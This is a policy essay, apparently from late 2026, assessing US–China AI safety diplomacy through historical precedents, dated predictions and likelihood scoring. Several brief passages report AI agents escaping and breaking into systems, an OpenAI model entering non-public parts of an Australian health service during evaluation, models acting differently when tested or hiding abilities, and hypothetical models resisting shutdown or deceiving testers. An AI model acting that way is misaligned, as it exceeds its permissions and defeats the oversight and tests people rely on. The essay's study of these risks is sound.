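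A sceptic can reasonably conclude that Beijing will use cooperation on a shared danger as leverage. But suspending climate talks with Americans didn't mean that Chinese leaders were unconcerned about the climate, since they could go on building solar farms. Similarly, a Chinese government that cut off AI talks might still fear losing control of AI.

The suspension was also fairly short. Xi and Biden agreed that November to resume a range of dialogues, and a year later their climate envoys issued the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023). The statement took two years to negotiate. CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* says wider disputes had stalled the previous deal, reached in 2021.

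Washington has done more lasting damage. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. That month he also announced that the country would leave the UN climate convention, which no other government has done, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026).

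A future US president could restart talks with China, but trade would be an obstacle. Li Shuo, in *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions*, expects Beijing to ask how Americans can cut emissions while blocking the country that makes about 80% of the world's solar equipment. Li also thinks countries now cut emissions more for economic reasons than under diplomatic pressure. If that is right, the safety measures most likely to last through a dispute over AI are those Chinese companies would want anyway, such as making agents follow instructions.

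### Fentanyl: cooperation at a price

In May 2019 China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control as a class, so chemists could no longer evade the law by slightly altering a molecule. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply. But Chinese suppliers kept selling the ingredients, and Mexican gangs used them to make the drug. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it restricted a list of finished models but let developers sell everything needed to reproduce them.

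The two governments were already arguing about synthetic opioids when Beijing suspended anti-drug cooperation in 2022, as ABC 17 News' *China suspends cooperation with US on range of issues* reported. Xi agreed to resume it in November 2023, and Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory. In 2025 Trump put a 20% tariff on Chinese goods because of fentanyl, then halved it that November after Beijing promised tighter control of the drug's ingredients.

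Xi and Trump both said in November 2026 that the cooperation had produced results, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives no figures. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, before the 2025 bargain, and better treatment could explain part of the fall, so it is hard to say how much China contributed.

Fentanyl kills many Americans and very few Chinese people, so it is hardly a shared threat. Beijing could withhold its help with little harm to China and later offer it again in exchange for concessions. A runaway AI system would endanger China too, so Chinese leaders have more reason to cooperate on AI without getting concessions. But if they think the danger is remote, they may treat AI safety as they treated fentanyl and ask for looser chip controls in return.

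### A training centre and a telephone

The nuclear security centre in Beijing is the clearest success on the list. In 2010 the two countries agreed to build it to teach people how to protect nuclear material from thieves and terrorists, and they opened it on 18 March 2016. They shared the cost, and it could train about 2,000 people a year, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016). Four American national laboratories contributed equipment and expertise, Sandia Labs says. Nuclear Security Summit's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority* (2016) lists exchanging good practice and demonstrating new security technology among the centre's purposes.

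The project was safe for both governments because it did not involve their secrets. The Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* says the two countries had cooperated in every area except the military, arguably the most important one. A joint AI centre might similarly teach standard safety tests without having access to either country's unreleased models. It would also need to open faster because AI develops quickly; ChatGPT didn't exist six years before the September 2026 summit.

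The military hotline has a much worse record. China accepted the current system in 2008 after decades of American requests. Either capital can request a call, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. When Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance vessel in March 2009, the Americans called and "No one answered." The two sides spoke about 24 hours later. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), Chinese staff did answer test calls and calls to exchange holiday greetings.

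Beijing sometimes gives a different account. Pentagon officials said in May 2021 that China's top military officer had ignored three attempts to reach him. A Chinese state newspaper replied that Beijing had already offered a conversation with the defence minister, The San Juan Daily Star reports. So at least one of these silences may have been partly due to a dispute over who should talk to whom.

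But the main problem is political. Chinese generals can't speak for the country without consulting its leaders, and those leaders suspect that Americans want hotlines to talk their way out of trouble after provoking China. This is a bad sign for the AI incident channel. Suppose an American model broke into a Chinese bank and Washington called to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. A suspicious official in Beijing would hear the kind of excuse he expects Americans to use hotlines for. Successful test calls would do little to show that Chinese officials would take such an explanation seriously.

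### Scoring the cases

The table puts the same five questions to each case, and then to two kinds of AI agreement.

| Case | Was the danger visible? | Did cooperation mean giving up an advantage? | Could the other side check compliance? | Was it tied to Taiwan or trade? | Did it survive the next crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease work after SARS | Yes | No | Partly | Not at first | Badly weakened by 2020 |
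| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Joint work had declined by 2018 |
| Climate | Increasingly | Somewhat | Mostly | Both | Interrupted, then abandoned by Washington |
| Fentanyl | Yes, in the United States | A little | Partly | Both | Suspended, then resumed |
| Nuclear security centre | Somewhat | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Military hotline | Yes | A little | Yes | Taiwan | No |
| AI incident warnings | Increasingly | A little | Partly | Trade and chips | Untested |
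| Checked limits on AI | Increasingly | Yes | Not reliably | Trade and chips | No agreement exists |

Neither government gave up anything as valuable as a lead in AI in any of the earlier cases, so these cases are not a precedent for verified limits on AI. Sending laboratories to Sierra Leone during the Ebola outbreak, for example, is not comparable to holding back a strategic industry. The cases are much more relevant to incident warnings and technical exchange.

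Visible danger seems to help cooperation. China had paid much less attention to earlier warnings, but it rebuilt its disease control system after SARS killed people and humiliated the government. AI has begun to produce visible accidents too. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites this year's escapes and break-ins by AI agents to argue that the two countries should make safety a shared priority. But none of these incidents has yet frightened a government as SARS did.

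Cooperation can still fail when the danger is visible. The hotline failed even though everyone could see that warships might collide. Cooperation on Ebola and the nuclear centre went better, perhaps because neither was tied to Taiwan or trade. AI is already tied to both countries' trade policies through chips, and Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced ones.

The two countries did cooperate while they were rivals, as supporters say. Smith recalls that Obama was confronting China over Taiwan, trade and cybersecurity during the Ebola response. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington can have a security interest in making AI safer without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. But the rivalry was milder during that earlier cooperation. A senior official from George W. Bush's administration told Seligsohn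 that Americans had presumed the Chinese were "good actors". The disease work, the Ebola response, the 2014 climate deal and the nuclear centre all date from 2016 or earlier, so we can't tell how much of their success was due to the subject and how much to the milder rivalry.

Sceptics also have less independent evidence than it appears. One decision in Beijing stopped the climate, fentanyl and military talks in August 2022, so the three breakdowns are closer to one failure than to three separate ones. Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* treats the visit as a lesson in how China links one issue to another. The episode is still strong evidence that a crisis over Taiwan could stop AI talks.

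The two governments tend to abandon cooperation for different reasons. Beijing has suspended it to punish Washington and restored it when relations improved. Washington has usually withdrawn because a new president disliked the policy or because money ran out, whatever China was doing. An AI agreement would need protection from both kinds of withdrawal. The governments could promise in writing to keep the incident channel open during any dispute, and Congress could fund the staff who run it for several years at a time. Smith recommends keeping a shared danger separate from the rest of the relationship. That worked for Ebola, but Beijing tied the two together in 2022, so a written promise might not hold.

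### Is AI more like a pathogen or a missile?

People who discuss AI incidents often think of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Y. Tony Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, thinks this is mostly the wrong template. A few states hold nuclear weapons in known places under chains of command, while AI models spread much more widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang wants an early-warning system for AI, and notes that the new channel has so far amounted to an open line between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff.

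The comparison with disease works well for open-weight models because, like a virus, they can't be recalled once they spread. A dangerous copy could turn up in a country that has no AI laboratories. Technical staff who exchange reports every week would be more likely to notice it than two politicians who talk by telephone. As with disease, local officials and companies will want to hide the first cases.

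The comparison works less well in three other respects. Companies and governments expect to gain enormously from the AI systems that might escape them, whereas nobody earns money from Ebola. Some AI models have also behaved differently when they recognised a test, which a virus can't do. Smith argues that viruses are easier to defeat than human threats because scientists can measure them, but much of that advantage is lost when a model hides its abilities. Finally, China could publish the COVID-19 genome, which laboratories everywhere used to make tests, without losing anything, but a company that published everything about an escaped model might give away its most valuable product.

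Unreleased models have more in common with missiles, because a few companies keep them in data centres that are hard to hide. Arms control is therefore the more useful comparison for designing limits that can be verified. The current US–China agreement is much weaker than an arms control treaty. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that makes rivals less secretive and accidents less likely to escalate. The agreement has no means of verification or enforcement.

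Cooperation on AI modelled on the world's defences against disease would need an equivalent of the WHO, which would be difficult to create. In February 2003 the WHO heard about SARS from an unofficial source and asked China to explain. On 2 April, while its investigators were still waiting for permission to visit Guangdong, it issued its toughest travel warning yet. They got permission the next day. About 40 American experts later worked in Beijing under UN credentials, an arrangement China found easier to accept than help from Washington. No international body can put similar pressure on a government that hides an AI accident, and the United States has left the WHO.

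## Setting predictions and scoring the US–China AI talks against them

The US–China AI Dialogue and the incident channel date only from September 2026, so supporters and sceptics can still write down what they expect before they know the results. If they don't, they can make almost any outcome fit their views, and supporters will call the next meeting progress while sceptics say it was just for show.

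A useful prediction has a date, a result that outsiders can observe, and a threshold that separates success from failure. One example is "Both governments will name the office that answers the incident channel by 30 June 2027." A prediction like "China will take AI safety seriously" can never turn out false, because it has no deadline and doesn't specify what observable result would count as failure. The best predictions also help show which of the three readings of Chinese motives is right.

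### Ten predictions

The percentages below are rough judgments of how likely each result would be if that reading were true. Readers who disagree can substitute their own if they do so before the deadline.

| Prediction | Strong | Low-priority | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 30 June 2027, the Dialogue holds two more sessions that both governments confirm. | 85% | 75% | 70% |
| 2. By 30 June 2027, both governments name the office that staffs the incident channel and say what counts as an incident. | 65% | 45% | 25% |
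| 3. By 31 December 2027, Beijing uses the channel to warn Washington about a Chinese model, and either government confirms it. | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 4. In the next Taiwan or chip dispute that leads Beijing to suspend other official talks, it still answers the channel within 24 hours. | 65% | 35% | 15% |
| 5. By 31 December 2027, government-backed testers in both countries run the same loss-of-control test and publish the results. | 40% | 20% | 10% |
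| 6. By 30 June 2027, the two governments agree on a common form for incident reports, in a deal that doesn't loosen American chip controls. | 45% | 35% | 15% |
| 7. By 31 December 2027, Beijing blocks an open-weight release and says it did so because the model resisted shutdown or deceived its testers. | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| 8. By 31 December 2027, a leading Chinese developer stops training a model or delays its release for at least three months over loss of control. | 30% | 10% | 5% |
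| 9. By 31 December 2027, a binding Chinese rule requires tests for deception or resistance to shutdown before a model's release. | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10. By 31 December 2027, Beijing publicly offers to limit its own most advanced AI and accept foreign inspection. | 15% | 2% | 1% |

Prediction 1 tests whether China is a viable partner for regular talks, 2 to 4 for incident warnings, 5 and 6 for technical exchange, and 10 for verified limits. Predictions 7 to 9 test what Chinese officials and companies would give up at home.

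The early thresholds are low because specialists have modest hopes for the Dialogue. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October discussion at Brookings, where Matt Sheehan named a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border AI incidents as worthwhile results for the next session. He also suggested technical exchanges on testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. If prediction 5 comes true, that suggestion would be partly fulfilled.

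Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, so prediction 2 doesn't require either government to reveal how its models work. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said "The short answer is no" when asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He cited different views of the risk and a lack of the necessary data. Prediction 10 therefore gets a low probability even on the strong reading.

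A prediction's success can be much stronger evidence than its failure. If Beijing blocked an open-weight release for the reasons in prediction 7, the likelihood ratio between the strong and low-priority readings would be 25 ÷ 5, or 5. A reader who had thought those two readings equally likely would then give the strong one 83%. If the deadline passed without such a decision, the ratio would be 75 ÷ 95, or about 0.8, and the strong reading would fall only from 50% to 44%.

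Several failures would weaken the strong reading more than one would. Chinese officials and companies could fulfil predictions 7 to 10 without American help. If all four failed, the combined ratio would be about 0.3, and the probability of the strong reading would fall from 50% to 23%. That somewhat overstates the drop, because a single decision in Beijing to put growth first could cause all four failures.

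Predictions 1, 2, 5 and 6 depend on both governments, so anyone scoring a failure has to find out which government refused. Prediction 4 applies only if there is a serious enough dispute. If there isn't one, the scorer should cancel the prediction rather than count it as a success.

### Two steps under Biden

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks in California the previous November. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second session before Biden left office.

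The two presidents made more progress on a narrower subject. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their own accounts of the meeting, so there is little doubt that both accepted it.

The statement was easy to accept because neither leader seemed to want to let software start a nuclear war, and neither had to admit inspectors. It also concerns commanders handing a decision to a machine, so Xi could have agreed to it without ever worrying about loss of control (*shikong*).

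### Bessent's explanation for the talks

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two delegations discussed guardrails and planned a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. The immediate worry was therefore misuse, as Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious weaknesses in the software of banks and other companies.

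Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. He doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. He also spoke of building "U.S. values" into best practices for AI and spreading them to the world. That is unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials who suspect that safety is a way to hold China back.

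According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators later said the opposite, that Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Each side attributed the talks to the other's weakness, and neither explanation requires anyone to fear losing control of AI.

If Bessent is right that Beijing wanted talks only because it was behind, its interest should have faded as it caught up. China Daily cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 9% on benchmark scores in May and about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. Beijing formally agreed to the Dialogue that same month. Benchmarks are a crude measure of who leads, and China still had fewer advanced chips, so this doesn't refute Bessent. But it makes the talks less likely to end as soon as China draws level.

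Observers disagreed about how much the May summit had achieved. Fudan University (2026) thought it had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Lim and Kok point out that the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but didn't formalise it.

### New York and Washington

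In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. Bessent had told Axios shortly beforehand that Washington was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

Bessent put his proposal for incident alerts to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

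The meeting went ahead even though, twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless but still sent He.

Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) carries the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement that Bessent and He led the two sides. The ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also reported. The earlier Geneva talks took place outside that mechanism.

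Putting AI under the trade talks helps because New York was the eighth round of those talks, so He and Bessent already had a working relationship and regular reasons to meet. But both men also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily disrupt their work on AI. Another drawback is that neither runs an agency that tests models.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. By the end of the visit, Beijing had accepted the incident channel that Bessent had proposed less than a week earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results, which include a US$30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts. None of the results loosens chip controls, although that was one of Xi's main requests. This counts against the idea that Beijing discusses AI safety only in exchange for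 chips. However, Xi did get something on trade, and the two sides may have made private promises.

Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) call the new working groups important because they could keep disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system required only recognition of "shared vulnerabilities", not strategic trust. He wanted designated contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures.

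### Comparing the two governments' texts

The American text of the September agreement is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the fact sheet's main sentences next to the Chinese ones. The table compares these sentences, and then what each government said about AI in November.

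| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one | The same |
| Planned topics | Checks before release, human authority over important decisions, incident alerts | None listed in the public summary |
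| Military decisions | Bessent reports an agreement that humans must always be involved | Xi says AI must always remain under human control; the official account mentions no military agreement |

The two September texts differ little on practical matters. Both promise a dialogue and a channel, but neither mentions loss of control, defines an incident or specifies who will answer the call. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it wasn't clear what the two sides would tell each other.

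The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention any such agreement. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a good reason to look for Chinese confirmation when an American official announces what Xi has agreed to.

Beijing also didn't want the Dialogue to seem to replace the United Nations. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), published two days after the summit results, the foreign ministry repeats its preference for the UN but calls talks with Washington an "important pathway".

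The main subject in May had been criminals and terrorists. By November, the planned topics had moved closer to loss of control. In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent said the Dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But only the American side had announced these topics, so the change is evidence of American interest.

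### New chip restrictions and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) explains that the new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Nvidia's second-best AI chip, the H200, remained the most advanced one China could buy under licence.

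That same day a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a US agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) quotes the spokesperson, Mao Ning, as opposing closed and exclusive groups in AI. Mao then confirmed that China and the United States were still in contact about the summit.

Xi went ahead with the meeting and met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power, according to Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). In Xinhua's account, Xi asked both countries to strengthen coordination against AI's security risks. Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

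Bessent said on his return that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering only "major" operations. A drone that picked its own target might violate the broader version but not the narrower one.

Xinhua's account doesn't mention the agreement. Xi has called for human control of AI for years, so he may well have said something that Bessent reasonably took as assent. But only the US reported the 2026 agreement, whereas both governments reported the 2024 nuclear statement. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is safer to call it Bessent's account of a conversation than a US–China commitment.

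Bessent also said that China was ordering very few H200s as it tried to build its own chips. If so, Beijing would have little reason to feign concern about AI safety just to buy more of them. It might still do so to get better chips, or the machines to make its own.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the next session of the Dialogue took place. The governments still hadn't announced a date two weeks before the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting fell within the deadline and touched on AI, but neither government appears to have called it the promised exchange, and there were no public reports of a separate session as of 5 December.

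Officials may have met quietly, the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the talks, or they may have missed the deadline. The fair score is "unconfirmed", because neither the September promise nor the lack of public confirmation proves whether the talks took place.

The channel was also unfinished in mid-November, with no published staffing, reporting threshold or procedure for handling an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

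A recent accident shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached any individual patient's records. The two governments haven't said whether the channel covers minor accidents or accidents in other countries, so nobody can say whether Washington should have told Beijing about this one, or judge whether either government has kept its promise to report.

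### Scoring the record

None of the ten predictions had come true by 5 December 2026, which is unsurprising so long before the deadlines. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 doesn't meet prediction 8, because it was too short and was meant to stop hackers. TC260's latest framework doesn't meet prediction 9, because it is voluntary.

We can also score the talks. For each event, the table gives one likelihood ratio for the strong reading against the low-priority reading, and another for the low-priority reading against the instrumental reading.

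| Event | Whose choice | Do all three readings predict it? | Strong ÷ low-priority | Low-priority ÷ instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session in Geneva and no second, 2024 | Both | Yes | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Statement on control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both | Yes | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Talks on AI guardrails in Beijing, May 2026 | Both | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Beijing accepts the incident channel without public chip relief, September | China, after an American proposal | Mostly | 1.1 | 1.3 |
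| Xi still meets Trump and raises AI risks after new chip restrictions, November | China | Mostly | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Bessent reports a military agreement that Beijing doesn't mention, November | Both | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No published staffing or threshold for the channel by mid-November | Both | Yes | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| No confirmed November exchange | Unknown | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Multiplying the columns gives likelihood ratios of about 0.9 for the strong reading against the low-priority one and 1.6 for the low-priority reading against the instrumental one. Someone who started with a one-third chance for each reading would end with about 35% for the strong, 40% for the low-priority and 25% for the instrumental. Two and a half years of diplomacy should therefore change a reader's view only slightly.

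The result doesn't depend much on the exact ratios. If the ratio for accepting the channel were 2 instead of 1.3, because Beijing got no public relief on chips, the instrumental reading would fall to 18% and the strong one would rise only to 39%. The ratios are judgments made with hindsight, so they deserve less trust than predictions written in advance.

Six of the eight events are predictable under every reading of China's motives. A government that feared uncontrollable AI would talk to Washington, and so would one that wanted prestige, chips or a calm trade relationship. People who conclude from the number of meetings that China is afraid are relying mostly on these six events.

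American decisions explain much of the record. Washington proposed the incident channel and tightened chip controls just before a summit, and Trump publicly rejected global rules while Bessent was negotiating. These decisions are evidence about the American side, and Beijing shouldn't get credit or blame for them.

China's choices are a little encouraging. Beijing accepted the channel quickly and didn't openly use AI talks to retaliate for the November restrictions. In 2022, it had used climate and anti-drug cooperation to retaliate. But it had other reasons for restraint this time. Xi was hosting a regional summit, and a trade truce he wanted to keep was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

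New information about the missing session could still change the score. Suppose we learned that Beijing had cancelled it because of the chip restrictions, and we gave that a 15% chance on the strong reading and 35% on the low-priority one. The ratio would be about 0.4, which is stronger evidence than anything in the table. If Washington had cancelled it, we would learn almost nothing about Chinese fear.

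### What to watch for in Miami

Trump and Xi have another chance to settle these questions at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that Washington had stripped much of the substance from the wider agenda, and that sources saw the summit as a backdrop for the two leaders to meet.

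Trade will probably take up most of the two sides' time. They still have to complete the tariff cuts they agreed on in September and decide what happens to the truce. Neither government has announced a specific goal for AI.

Another joint appeal for human control of AI would barely help to distinguish the three readings, because Xi would make it under any of them. It would be more useful if Beijing confirmed the military agreement in its own words, or if both governments named the people who will answer the incident channel. If the presidents don't extend the truce, a trade fight in January could test prediction 4 early, provided the incident channel is working by then.
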